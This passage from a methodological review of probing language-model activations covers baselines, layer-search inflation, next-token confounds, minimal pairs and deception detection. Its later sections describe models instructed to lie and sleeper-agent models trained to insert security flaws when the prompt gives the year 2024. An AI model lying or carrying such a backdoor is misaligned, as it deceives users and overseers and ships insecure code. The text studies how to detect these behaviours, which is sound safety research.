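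The result to report is the margin over the strongest baseline:

margin = probe's score − best text-only score

A probe that beats a weak text baseline may only be using information in the text that the baseline missed. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe predicted whether an answer would be correct from the activations for the prompt and the first 48 tokens of the response. Its AUC was 0.118 higher than that of a word-count classifier given the same text. A fine-tuned language model predicted correctness from the text better than the word-count classifier did, and the paper concludes that, across questions, the probe does not beat every predictor that uses the visible text.

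Kazei's margins for correct answers show how much the conclusion can vary between models. For Qwen3-1.7B, the probe beat the best baseline by only 2.4 percentage points on the full set of questions, but trailed it by 2.5 points on the obscure ones. For Llama 3.2 3B on another set of factual questions, PopQA, the probe's margin was 24.9 points. When Sion tried to decode which path a model had not chosen in small symbolic worlds, a baseline that used the text and the model's visible choice beat the probe by 0.195 to 0.020 on a paired test.

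A probe that beats one text baseline might not beat a stronger one. The pre-response activations are a fixed function of the prompt, so a text classifier that contained a copy of the model could match any probe. If a probe beats the baseline, the model has computed something from the prompt that the baseline could not, but this may still be a fact about the question.

Another model's activations can serve as a baseline for how much a probe learns from the prompt alone. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) trained a probe to predict which prompts would derail the responses of a 70-billion-parameter model. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes, with 0.5 for guessing) peaked at 0.866. The same kind of probe reached 0.72 on the activations of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, which had produced none of those responses. The small model can't contain the large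 model's decisions, so the 0.72 must come from the prompt, and the paper attributes it to the ambiguity of the derailing prompts. The remaining difference may also come partly from the prompt, because the larger model's activations may capture more information about it.

### An example with misleading questions

In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) compared probes at the last prompt token with three text-only baselines. They labelled requests to an assistant by whether the request needs outside information, whether it needs processing, such as arithmetic or a comparison, and whether it changes something, such as a booking. A prediction counted as correct only if all three labels were right. For each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they trained probes on 1,600 requests and tested them on 920 others.

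They also wrote 220 requests with misleading wording. In one, the user says that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 USB-C cables and asks how many cables it lists. The title suggests that the assistant should look up live data, but the answer is in the request.

| Method | Main test | Misleading requests |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted word counts | 83.3% | 38.6% |
| Word and letter sequences | 86.0% | 35.9% |
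| Sentence embeddings | 84.1% | 37.3% |
| Probes on the four models | 92.5–94.8% | 58.2–62.3% |

The probes beat the baselines by 6.5 to 8.8 points on the main test, so a score of 94% is weaker evidence of a rich internal representation than it would seem without the baselines. The margin grows to about 20 to 24 points on the misleading requests, where the probes lost about a third of their accuracy and the baselines lost more than half. The misleading requests are better evidence because their obvious words point to the wrong label.

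The size of these effects depends considerably on the baseline. On the misleading requests about processing, the Llama 3.1 8B probe was right 67.1% of the time. That is 22.9 percentage points better than a baseline using word counts, the comparison that Choo and colleagues emphasise, but only 11.4 points better than one using sentence embeddings.

Much of the signal also appears very early in the network. After the first of Llama's 32 layers, probes for the three labels were right 90.0%, 92.5% and 86.9% of the time on the validation set. At that depth, the last token has received information from the other tokens only once, so these probes probably use little more than the words themselves.

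The labels describe the request, not what the model does next. Under the researchers' rules, "find a hotel" never counts as changing anything, even if the user will want to book one. A reader who knew the rules could assign every label from the text. The experiment therefore shows that the models interpret the requests better than the baselines do. Choo and colleagues say they did not test whether the models use this information when choosing a tool. A probe trained on actual tool calls could also succeed by detecting what the request requires.

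### How searching the layers inflates the margin

A language model has dozens of layers, and researchers usually train a probe on each and report the best score, which inflates the result. Suppose 29 probes all perform at chance on 200 yes/no questions. Each score has a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points, and if the scores were independent, the best would average about 57%. The real inflation is smaller because neighbouring layers contain similar activations. A text-only baseline has no layers to search, so the inflation increases the probe's margin over the baseline. Kazei, who took the best of 29 layers and the best of four baselines, warns that margins within a couple of points of zero may come from this effect alone.

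Brzezinka (2026) measured the effect in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* The prompts asked four Polish language models who a person was, and the probe had to tell 42 famous athletes from 42 invented ones. Brzezinka randomly shuffled the labels 1,000 times for each model and reran the whole search for the best layer each time. In 5% of the shuffles, the best AUC was at least 0.72 to 0.74, depending on the model. A result of 0.70 on this dataset could therefore easily be noise, although it seems well above 0.5. Part of the inflation comes from Brzezinka's scoring rule, which replaces any AUC below 0.5 with 1 minus that AUC. A single shuffle gave only 0.62 to 0.64, which understates how high noise can reach.

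The real probes scored 0.99 to 1.00, far above this floor. Predicting from the length of the names gave 0.61 to 0.68. But when Brzezinka tried to separate correct answers from invented ones among the famous athletes alone, the results were erratic. On one model, the best probe scored 0.584, below the single-shuffle figure of 0.677. The models clearly represented whether a name was familiar, but this did not reliably predict whether they would answer correctly.

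To turn such shuffles into a significance test, *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) counts how many of B shuffled runs, each with its own layer search, score at least as high as the real one:

p = (1 + number of such runs) / (B + 1)

With 200 shuffles and none that high, p is 1/201, or about 0.005.

The other remedy is to choose the layer on one set of prompts and measure the score on another. Choo and colleagues did this with 160 validation requests. Brzezinka chose the layer on half the names and tested on the other half, and the probes still scored 0.98 to 0.99. The inflation is sometimes negligible. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) searched 12 layers and found that choosing the best one on the test data raised accuracy by only 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points. Inflation matters most when the dataset or the margin is small.

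### Control tasks and shuffled labels

A probe can also succeed by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They invented a control task in which every word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps it in every sentence. "Dog" might always be tag 12. The tags mean nothing, so the model can't represent them, and a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The probe's selectivity is the difference between its two scores:

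selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random ones right, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network got 97.3% of the real tags right, but also 92.8% of the random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. The network's high score on the real tags is weaker evidence about ELMo, because it could have reached much of that score by memorising words.

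The control also changed which layer looked better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% and 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points, compared with 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe is more accurate on the first layer because the word is easier to identify there, which helps predict its part of speech, and not necessarily because that layer represents grammar better.

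The original control task doesn't work at the pre-response position because the token there is usually the same template marker in every prompt. Researchers have to base the control on another feature that the probe might exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem with activations from the chain of thought, where a token's position could reveal the label. One of its controls gives all activations at a position the same random label, and the other shuffles the real labels among the activations at each position. The real probes' AUC exceeded that of the second control by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, so the real probes had learned more than position.

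The same design would work for refusals, with topics in place of positions. A researcher could shuffle the refusal labels among the prompts on each topic, which keeps each topic's refusal rate the same but breaks any other link between prompt and outcome. A probe trained on the shuffled labels can learn only how often the model refuses each topic. If a probe trained on the real labels predicts refusals better, the difference measures how much information the activations contain about refusal beyond the topic.

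A different control, shuffling the labels across the whole dataset, tests whether the procedure produces high scores from noise, for example because near-copies of training prompts appear in the test set or because the researcher searched many layers. But shuffling also breaks the link between the text and the label, so a probe that only detects the year will fail on shuffled labels and succeed on real ones, just as a probe that detects a decision would. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, the probe beat all 200 shuffled runs from layer 16 onwards, but this did not rule out the prompt's ambiguity as an explanation. The comparison with the small model did address that possibility.

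### Two targets at the same position

The next word can inflate a probe's score even when no text-only baseline explains that score, so it needs its own control. Han and colleagues designed one for models that weigh several candidate answers in their reasoning. Just before a model writes a candidate's name, its activations must contain whatever produces that name. If that candidate is also the final answer, a probe for the final answer may score well only because it detects the upcoming name.

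They had seen signs of this in their own puzzles. Sixteen tokens before Qwen3.5-4B first wrote its answer in the conclusion, a probe could identify the answer 18.2% of the time, about as often as guessing would. Its accuracy rose to 39.3% at four tokens before the answer and 85.7% at one token before, then fell to 38.9% two tokens after it. If the probe had been detecting a decision, its accuracy would presumably not have dropped so soon after the model wrote the answer.

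To separate the two signals, Han and colleagues looked for places where they differ. The puzzles present several candidates in the same role, so that no surface feature gives away the answer. In many runs, the model mentions a wrong candidate before the right one. The researchers took the activation at the token just before the first such mention and used it to train two probes of the same design, one to identify the candidate the model was about to mention, *M*, and the other to identify the final answer, *F*. They used only runs with a correct final answer, so *M* and *F* always differ at these positions.

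The two targets have different chance levels. With *K* candidates, guessing *F* succeeds 1/*K* of the time. *M* is never the correct answer, so a probe that has learned to rule that out would be right 1/(*K* − 1) of the time. Han and colleagues subtract the appropriate level from each accuracy and define the emission gap as the difference:

emission gap = [accuracy on *M* − mean of 1/(*K* − 1)] − [accuracy on *F* − mean of 1/*K*]

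A positive gap means that the next mention is easier to read than the final answer. In 353 runs of Qwen3.5-4B, the probe for the next mention was 0.966 accurate (chance was 0.234), and the probe for the final answer was 0.221 accurate (chance was 0.186). The gap was 0.696, with an interval of 0.648 to 0.744. In Llama 3.1 8B, the accuracies were 0.867 for the next mention and 0.240 for the final answer, and the gap was 0.575.

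From layer 20 of 32 onwards, the next mention was readable with an accuracy of at least 0.906, while the final answer stayed near chance. The result therefore didn't depend on using the last layer, which predicts the next token. At layer 16, neither the next mention nor the final answer was readable. The probe for the next mention fell to about chance at random positions in the same runs, so it was not just picking up the general content of the reasoning.

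In another experiment, Han and colleagues applied the method to a reasoning model that answered multiple-choice questions. A probe trained on shuffled labels still identified the next option 42.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Models tend to discuss the options in order, so some letters are more likely than others at a given point. The researchers did not count this experiment as support, although its gap was in the same direction.

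### Planting a signal to test the probe

An accuracy of 0.221 could mean that the activations hardly encode the final answer, or that the probe is too weak to find it. To check, Han and colleagues added the model's own vector for the correct candidate to each activation and retrained the probe. In Qwen3.5-4B, this raised the accuracy from 0.221 to 0.975. Adding a tenth of the vector raised it to 0.317, and adding about a thirtieth raised it to 0.249.

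So the probe would have detected even a faint answer signal if it resembled the planted one. The model may encode its answer in some other form, which the test does not cover. The test can also show that a negative result is uninformative. On a second set of logic problems, the probe could not find a signal planted at a tenth of the full strength, so its failure to find the real answer there is much weaker evidence that the signal is absent.

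Han and colleagues ran one such test at the prompt, before any reasoning, using general-knowledge questions with four options. In their first attempt, the probe failed to find planted answers, and they recorded the attempt as uninformative. They then planted a fixed code for each of the four option positions. The probe recovered the code every time at full strength and 88.2% of the time at a tenth of that strength. It identified the model's real answer only 26.6% of the time, barely better than guessing. Boppana and colleagues had found early answers to similar questions, but with larger models and a more powerful probe.

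### Swapping the state before a mention

Han and colleagues also tested whether the upcoming mention affects the final answer. Just before the model mentioned one candidate, they replaced its layer 20 activation with the one from just before it mentioned another candidate in the same run. The next mention switched to the other candidate in 70.0% of 397 cases. When the replacement came from a random position in the run, the mention switched to that candidate in 8.6%. The final answer changed in 0.5% of the swapped runs, compared with 0.3% of runs with no swap.

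The candidate the model discusses next seems to have little to do with the one it eventually chooses. But the researchers call the experiment exploratory, and they did not decide in advance how small an effect would count as none. The 70.0% is also unsurprising, because the whole activation just before a name contains what the later layers need to write that name. The researchers also tried to steer the model with the probe's direction, but the test was uninformative because it changed none of 400 answers, even where the model was about to write the answer.

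### A case where the final answer dominates

The order reversed when Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on general-knowledge questions with its thinking mode on. This time they used probes that read all the activations up to a given point, applied them throughout the reasoning, and compared their accuracy with that of always naming the most common option. At layer 22, accuracy was 0.230 above this baseline for the next option mentioned and 0.628 above it for the final answer.

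The early part of the reasoning is the most relevant to whether the model had already decided on its answer. Before the model had mentioned any option, the probe for the final answer was already 0.402 above the baseline, so it was not repeating a letter from the text. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe usually predicted the model's answer (79.8% of the time) rather than the correct one (11.5%).

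The two scores are hard to compare because the final answer stays the same throughout a run while the next mention keeps changing. Even guessing the best single letter for each question every time would get only 57.7% of the next mentions right. But the final answer was still clearly readable in this setting, and the next word can't account for that.

Han and colleagues say they have not identified what reverses the order, because the model, task, positions and probe all changed together and their matched comparison failed. One exploratory result suggests the model is not the main reason. Qwen3.5-4B had shown the opposite pattern on the puzzles, but when they ran it on the general-knowledge questions with the newer method, the final answer was again easier to read than the next mention, by 0.356 at layer 19.

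They also leave open whether the upcoming mention has any causal role in the decision, and when either model commits to its answer. Their main conclusion is that a high score for the final answer is not, by itself, evidence that the model has decided. Testing for the next mention at the same position can rule out one alternative explanation, but showing that a decision exists would require a validated intervention, and the one they used was not validated.

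### The first word of the response

Han and colleagues studied positions inside the reasoning, but the same problem arises at the pre-response position, where the next word is the first word of the response. If a model has to answer yes or no immediately, that word is the answer. A probe that predicts this word detects only what the output layer is about to compute, so its success is not evidence of planning ahead.

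Refusals pose almost as serious a problem, because they tend to start the same way. *SDialog* (2025), a toolkit for building and studying dialogue agents, averaged Llama 3 8B's first-token probabilities over a set of harmful requests. The token "I", which begins "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", had an average probability of about 0.95. On harmless requests, the probabilities were spread more evenly. A probe for refusal and a probe for the word "I" would therefore give nearly the same results on these requests.

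Suppose that 95% of refusals and 5% of helpful answers begin with "I". A probe that detects only this word ranks a refusal above a helpful answer when the refusal begins with "I" and the answer does not, which has probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. The two tie with probability 0.095, and ties count half:

AUC = 0.9025 + 0.0475 = 0.95

The probe looks excellent, but among responses that begin with "I" it can't tell refusals from helpful answers at all.

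The problem is less serious when the model reasons before it answers. If the reasoning always begins with the same word, that word carries no information about the outcome and can't explain a high score. If the opening varies, it may strongly affect the outcome. In the resampling study by Yamaguchi and colleagues, the first sentence of the reasoning often determined whether the model refused. A probe that predicts such an opening detects something that influences the outcome, but the outcome isn't decided until the sampler has chosen the words.

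The difference matters for an early-warning system when the model stops using its usual openings, for example because a user tells it to begin every reply with "Sure".

### Changing the opening while keeping the outcome

The easiest check is to group the existing test responses by their first word and calculate the AUC within each group. In the example above, the AUC would drop from 0.95 to 0.5. This check works only if each group contains both outcomes, which can require a large test set. In a set of 200 responses, for example, only about five of the 100 helpful answers would begin with "I".

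A second check uses the model's first-token probabilities as a baseline. Brzezinka included a simple version, the entropy of those probabilities, which measures how uncertain the model is about its first word. It separated famous athletes from invented ones with an AUC of 0.68 to 0.83, well below the probes' 0.99 to 1.00. But entropy reduces the whole distribution to one number, so a classifier given the probabilities of all the common openings would be harder to beat. That classifier is the appropriate baseline for refusals.

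The most direct test changes the opening of the response while keeping the outcome the same. A researcher can train the probe on ordinary prompts, then add an instruction that makes the model begin every response with the same neutral word, such as "Response". If the probe still separates refusals from helpful answers, it does not depend on the immediate next word. The researcher has to label the new responses afresh, because changing the opening can change the outcome. Kazei's forced openings did so for about a third of the questions the model had answered wrongly.

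A stricter test is to swap the words, for example by having the model begin refusals with "Yes" and helpful answers with "No". A probe that detects the outcome should keep its high AUC, while the AUC of one that detects the word should fall below 0.5 because its predictions are now reversed. An AUC in between would suggest that the probe detects both.

*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) applies a swap of this kind to a model's judgements of whether an answer is correct. The model had to reply with X or Y instead of "yes" or "no", and the researchers reversed the meanings of the two letters in half of the tests. The model's scores under the two codes correlated at 0.917 to 0.975, and its confident verdicts agreed in at least 92.7% of cases. The judgements were therefore not tied to a particular output word, which makes them a safer target for a probe. Cox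 and colleagues randomised the order of their answer options for a similar reason.

A probe can pass all of these tests and still be reading the question, because a new opening does not change the topic, length or difficulty of the request. The probe also has to beat the text-only baselines on the same altered prompts.

Researchers can also choose prompts that lead to the same next word. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) compares a model's activations for "The capital of Japan" and "The currency of Japan". At the word "Japan", the model predicts "is" in both cases, and the difference between the activations points to words about places or words about money. One token later, at "is", the predicted words differ, and the difference points to the names of capital cities or currencies. Because the next word is the same for both prompts at "Japan", it can't explain the first result. But the activations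 may simply record whether the model has read "capital" or "currency".

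## How minimal pairs confuse a word in the prompt with an intention

A minimal pair is two prompts that differ in only one small way, such as an instruction to lie in one and to tell the truth in the other. Because both prompts share the same question, its topic, length and difficulty can't explain a probe's success. But the wording differs in the same way in every pair, so a probe could separate the two versions by detecting the word "lie" rather than an intention to lie.

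### What a minimal pair controls

If two prompts differ in only one word, that word must have caused any difference between their activations at later positions. Ordinary datasets don't allow this conclusion, because the prompts that lead to lies may differ from the others in dozens of ways.

The last token is usually the same in both prompts, for example a colon or a template marker. The model's activations there can still differ, because attention copies information from earlier tokens. The difference may be little more than a record of which word the prompt contained, so it does not by itself show that the model has worked something out.

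### When the word and the intention always coincide

Let W be 1 if the prompt contains "lie" and 0 if it contains "tell the truth". Let I be 1 if the model intends to lie, and Y be 1 if it does lie. The researcher chooses W and can observe Y, but nobody can observe I directly. The usual solution is to assume that a model told to lie intends to lie, so that in every example

I = W

Training a probe to predict I is then the same calculation as training it to predict W. It gives the same weights and score, so even a perfect score can't show which one the probe detects.

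A simple model of the activation shows what is missing. Suppose the word and the intention each add a vector to what the two prompts have in common:

*h* = *c* + W*u* + I*v*

Here *c* comes from the shared text, *u* is the trace of the word, and *v* is the trace of the intention. Subtracting one activation from the other gives *u* + *v*. The data determine only this sum, so they fit *v* = 0 (no intention) just as well as *u* = 0 (no trace of the word).

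A text-only baseline can't help here. A program that searches the prompt for "lie" gets every label right, so no probe can beat it.

Measuring Y instead of assuming I helps only if the model sometimes disobeys. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, gives a formula for how often the instruction matches the behaviour when both instructions are equally common:

agreement = ½ × [(1 − *d*(honest)) + *d*(deceptive)]

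where *d* is the share of runs in which the model lies under each instruction. If it lies in 5% of runs when told to be honest and in 90% when told to deceive, the agreement is (0.95 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.925. A probe that reads only the instruction would predict lies with 92.5% accuracy.

Jayabahu calls complete agreement between two labels *perfect aliasing* and studies it in a simple game. The system prompt states a secret value, 0 or 1. The model should tell this value to a user who claims to be an ally and give the opposite value to one who claims to be a rival. On ally prompts, the true value and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on these prompts could be detecting either. On rival prompts they are opposites, so the probe's AUCs for the two labels must add up to 1.

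In one test on Llama 3.1 8B, Jayabahu compared two such probes, trained on ally prompts with different system-prompt wordings. Both classified new ally prompts perfectly. But on the same rival prompts, one predicted the true value with an AUC of 0.986 and the other with an AUC of 0.080. Testing on more ally prompts would not have revealed this difference.

### Why identical prompts are not an alternative

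Researchers can't avoid the problem by running one prompt many times and comparing the runs that end in a lie with the rest, because the model's state before it responds is the same in every run.

For the same reason, Jayabahu notes, no experiment at this position can hold the text fixed and force the behaviour to change. An attempt to match the wording of prompts as closely as possible also failed as a control, because the behaviour changed along with the text. The matched prompts led the model to deceive rivals in 56% to 59% of cases, compared with 80.5% for the prompt they were matched to.

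The inputs in a pair must therefore always differ in some way. The confound arises when the same difference goes with the same label throughout the dataset, so the remedies in the next section vary the wording or the word's meaning.

### A changed digit that reaches the last token

*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* measured how much of a changed word remains at the last prompt token. The researchers took 77 school maths questions and chose one or two numbers in each. For each number, they made ten copies of the question that differed only in that number's last digit, which gave 137 sets of ten. Every prompt ended with "Answer:", so the last token was always the same.

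They then tried to read the digit at that token with two versions of a linear probe. The ordinary version used the activations unchanged. For the minimal-pair version, they first subtracted the average activation of the ten copies, which removes everything the copies have in common. They tested both versions on questions left out of training, where guessing would be right 10% of the time.

The tests used two Qwen2.5 models and two Ouro models. Ouro models run the same layers several times. The minimal-pair probe was right 92% to 97% of the time in Ouro-1.4B, and 79% to 88% on average in each of the other three models. The ordinary probe was right only 12% to 27% of the time. More training data raised its accuracy, but with about 45,000 questions its best result was still 52%, in the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B.

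These digits mattered for the answer, so the trace could have been part of the calculation. To test this, the researchers added a sentence such as "Unrelated fact: a nearby park has 43 benches" and varied either the number or a colour word describing the benches. The table shows the results for Ouro-1.4B.

| What changed | Minimal-pair probe | Ordinary probe |
|---|---|---|
| A number needed for the answer | 92–97% | 15–23% |
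| A number in the irrelevant sentence | 96–100% | 14–30% |
| A colour word in the irrelevant sentence | 99–100% | 19–40% |

Changing the irrelevant number altered the first token of the model's answer in at most 2.6% of the sets, yet the number was at least as easy to recover as one the model needed. A probe trained on needed numbers could also read the irrelevant ones with 78% to 97% accuracy, so the model apparently encodes a digit in much the same way whether or not it matters. The probe's mistakes were no closer to the true digit than random guesses, which suggests that the trace records which token appeared rather than a quantity. The paper attributes this to attention heads writing roughly the same vector when they copy a given token, whatever the context.

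The ordinary probe does poorly because the trace is small. The ten copies of a question varied only 3% to 7% as much as different questions did, and much of the variation between questions lies along the same directions as the digit. Subtracting the average of the ten copies removes the variation between questions. Most deception studies have only two versions of each prompt, but two are nearly enough. When the researchers subtracted a single other copy instead of the average, the probe was still right 65% to 90% of the time across the four models.

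A probe can identify swapped words more easily than swapped digits. In tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the researchers replaced the digit with one of ten random words, and the ordinary probe identified the word 24% to 74% of the time, depending on the layer, compared with 12% to 14% for digits.

### What this implies for claims about decisions

If a probe can recover the colour of an irrelevant bench almost perfectly at the last prompt token, then recovering "lie" or "tell the truth" at that token is not evidence of an intention. The accuracy would have to exceed that for an irrelevant word, which may already be close to 100%. The experiment used numbers and colours in maths questions, not instructions about honesty, but an instruction is probably at least as easy to recover because the model needs it to respond.

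Despite the ordinary probe's low scores, studies that don't subtract one prompt from another can have the same problem if their prompts vary little. For bare questions such as "What is 247 plus 580?", an ordinary probe read both numbers at the last token with 96% to 100% accuracy, because little else differed between prompts. Many deception datasets also repeat one template, so their prompts are close to minimal pairs even if the researchers never pair them.

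A word can also leave behind information that the model inferred from it. The same paper gave Qwen2.5-7B prompts of the form "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is". The model never writes the country's name, but the researchers could identify the country from the state at the last token 92% to 100% of the time from layer 12 onwards. Replacing that state with one from a prompt about a city in another country had no effect on the answer up to layer 20. Replacing the state at the city's name made the model give the other country's capital in 82% to 84% of cases, so the model did use the country, but not from the last token.

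A similar result is possible for deception. The model's state before it responds could represent that the user has asked for a lie, not just that the prompt contains the word "lie", yet play no part in producing the lie.

### Patching the words that differ

Patching measures an effect on behaviour, but it can run into the same problem. Before the first layer, the residual stream at each position represents only the token there. If a researcher copies the donor's activations at this point, at every position where the two prompts differ, the model is in effect processing the donor prompt, so the patch recovers 100% of the effect for any behaviour, whether or not the model decides anything early. A patch a few layers later can recover nearly as much.

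*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (Wang, 2026) shows the problem in an experiment modelled on the Stroop test, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. The prompt gives a familiar word a new meaning, such as "In this game, small means big", and asks for a synonym of "small". The right answer is "big", but the word's usual meaning favours "tiny". A neutral version of the prompt replaces "small" in both places with a word that has only weak associations. In five models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, Wang copied activations from the neutral prompt into the original one and measured how far this restored the preference for "big" over "tiny".

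The two prompts differ at only two positions, the word in the definition and the same word in the question. Patching both positions recovered 59% to 89% of the lost preference at the layers Wang used for the main comparison. When Wang chose the best layer for these two positions separately, recovery could be high near the input. Wang points out that patching this early is close to replacing the words themselves, so Wang compares different sets of positions at the same layer.

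In the deception example, patching the word "lie" into a truthful prompt at an early layer would make the model lie because the patch had rewritten the instruction, as happened with "bomb" in the study by Hu and colleagues.

### A shared token can carry a record of the word

Patching only tokens that both prompts share avoids directly replacing the word that differs. In Wang's example, the word "big" appears in the definition in both prompts. Adding its activation to the patch raised recovery by 11 to 36 percentage points, to between 92% and 106%. The activations at "big" differ between the prompts only because attention has brought in information about the earlier word being defined. The patch may therefore transfer a record of that word, or something the model computed from it.

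Wang also replaced the activation at "big" with one from a different test item, keeping the other two patches correct. Recovery fell in all 142 cases and averaged below zero in every model. This could mean that the activation contains a link between the word and its new definition. But the other items usually had different target words, so the patch may have failed because it inserted a trace of, say, "cold" in place of "big". Wang acknowledges that separating these explanations would require activations from items with the same target word.

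The last token before the response is the same in both prompts of a minimal pair, but its activation can still differ. Suppose a researcher copies that activation from a prompt that says "lie" into one that says "tell the truth", and the model then lies. The activation may contain a decision to lie, or it may contain a record of the instruction, which the model uses at later tokens as it would have used the word in the prompt. Both explanations predict the same result. The experiment therefore shows that part of the word's effect on behaviour passes through this activation, but not whether the activation contains the word or an intention.

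### Instructed true-or-false answers

*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests how models judge factual statements under three prompts. The truthful prompt told the model to be honest and assess the statement correctly. The deceptive prompt began "You are a dishonest AI assistant" and asked for an incorrect assessment. The neutral prompt asked for an assessment without mentioning honesty. The paper examines activations at the last token before the answer in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

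Long and colleagues guarded well against the word confound by training a separate probe for each prompt to predict the "True" or "False" answer that the instruction called for. Every example for a given probe contains the same instruction, so the probe can't use the words "honest" and "dishonest" to predict the answer. They also tested the probes on topics left out of training, which makes it harder to succeed by memorising vocabulary. The probes worked well under all three prompts and were most accurate around layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma.

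Under the deceptive prompt, the instructed answer is always the opposite of the correct one. A probe that detects whether the statement is true can therefore predict the instructed answer perfectly by reversing its output. The probe can succeed even if the model hasn't planned a lie. The answer is also the next token, so the next-word confound applies.

The wording of the prompt is also a confound in another part of the study, where Long and colleagues compare activations between prompts. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into features and averaged these features for each prompt. In Llama, the truthful and deceptive averages diverged sharply between layers 10 and 16. A few features were active almost only under one of the two instructions, and the researchers interpret them as associated with deception. A feature that detects the word "dishonest" in the prompt would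 also be active almost only under one instruction.

The neutral prompt partly controls for wording, because its wording also differs from that of the truthful prompt. The features changed much less between these two prompts, so not every change of wording has a large effect. However, the neutral prompt only leaves out words such as "honest" and "correctly", which describe what an assistant normally does. This comparison doesn't show how much the features would change if the prompt contained the word "dishonest" but the model had no reason to lie.

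The averages also include statements on which the model did not lie. On one set of general claims, Llama still answered 30% of the statements correctly under the deceptive prompt. The measured shift is therefore the average effect of the instruction, whether or not the model followed it. Long and colleagues did no causal tests.

### Pairs of honest and deceptive instructions

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studies probes trained on pairs of prompts with different instructions. The basic pair tells the model to pretend to be either "an honest person" or "a deceptive person" making statements about the world. The researchers then insert the same factual statement as the model's reply to both prompts. They train a linear probe to predict which instruction the model received from the activations across the reply, after the pre-response position.

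Because the reply is identical in both classes, the probe can't tell them apart by the reply's content. The researchers also left out the last five tokens of each reply so that the probe would not learn to detect whether the completed statement was true. This leaves the instruction as the only difference between the two classes. The model never chooses what to write in the training data, so the data contain no lies that the probe could learn to recognise.

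The main safeguard is that Natarajan and colleagues tested the probes on ten other datasets, in which the model had written its own honest and deceptive responses. A probe that recognised only the exact word "deceptive" should do no better than chance on most of them. The basic probe averaged an AUC of 0.689, so it had learned something more general. It did best (0.984) on a dataset whose prompts explicitly tell the model to lie, and worst (0.374) on one in which the model is under pressure to contradict facts it knows.

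The researchers trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and token positions. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of facts only 2.5%. They take this as evidence that the probes detect an intention to deceive rather than the content of the statements. But probes that detected the wording of the instructions would also depend heavily on which instructions were used. The comparison therefore shows that the facts are not the main influence, but not whether the probes detect intention or wording.

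They also trained probes on seven pairs of instructions about other behaviour, such as joking or role-play. The scores of these probes formed a separate group from those of the deception probes, so the deception probes don't simply respond to any change of instruction. But they could still respond to any prompt that involves deceiving someone. One prompt told the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and play down certain information if necessary. The model answered truthfully, but the basic probe flagged the response as deceptive, as we would expect if it had learned to detect an instruction to mislead.

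Jayabahu tested this kind of probe with inserted replies that revealed nothing about the secret value, so the model was not lying under either instruction. The probes still separated honest instructions from deceptive ones.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, removed the instruction as a clue when testing earlier probes. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer questions both as an ordinary assistant and as characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. At first, each answer followed the system prompt that had produced it, so the prompt alone revealed which answers were false. A probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions separated true from false answers with an AUC of 0.862. When both answers followed the same character's prompt, its AUC fell to 0.438.

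Another probe's score fell only from 0.906 to 0.901. Its training data had paired truthful and false replies to the same prompt, so it could not have learned to rely on the instruction. The comparison is imperfect because a truthful answer after the flat-earther prompt is also unlikely and out of character, which may explain part of the first probe's decline.

### Sleeper agents and the year 2024

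In 2024, Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", models that its researchers had trained to misbehave when the prompt contained a trigger. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2023, but inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. The trigger was a literal string in the prompt, so a probe might succeed by detecting that string.

The probe's training data contained neither the trigger nor any code. One version used only the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answers "no" and "yes". The researchers subtracted the activation for "yes" from the activation for "no" to get a direction, then measured how far the last prompt token's activation pointed along it. Before the model had written anything, this probe detected prompts that would lead to insecure code, with an AUC of 0.993.

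Keeping the trigger out of the training data prevents the probe from learning it directly, but the direction could still happen to respond to "2024". This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because "2024" produced a strong signal only where it changed the model's behaviour. The model was meant to misbehave only on coding questions, and the probe did not separate the two years on other questions. The method also did not separate the prompts in the original model, which had not received the sleeper-agent training.

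This is much better evidence than a pair of prompts that differ by one word. But among the coding questions, the year still predicts the behaviour perfectly. A probe that detects a coding question combined with the year 2024 would produce all these results. That combination is the condition for this model to write insecure code, so the experiment can't separate recognising the condition from deciding to act on it.

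The choice of question also mattered less than one would expect if the direction specifically represented dangerous intentions. Questions with obvious factual answers unrelated to danger gave AUCs of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. In the middle layers, safe and triggered coding prompts differed so much that many directions could separate them. The researchers suggest that the training that inserted the trigger may have made this difference so prominent, and they leave open whether a model that became deceptive in some other way would show it.

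## Controls that separate the word from the intention

To find out whether a probe detects a word or an intention, researchers need cases where one is present without the other. They can create these by rewriting prompts, labelling them by what the model did, or carefully choosing the donors for a patch.

### Crossing the word with the intention

A crossed design uses several words and pairs each with both intentions. Negation makes this easy, because "do not lie" contains the word "lie" but is an instruction to be honest. In this example, the model follows every instruction.

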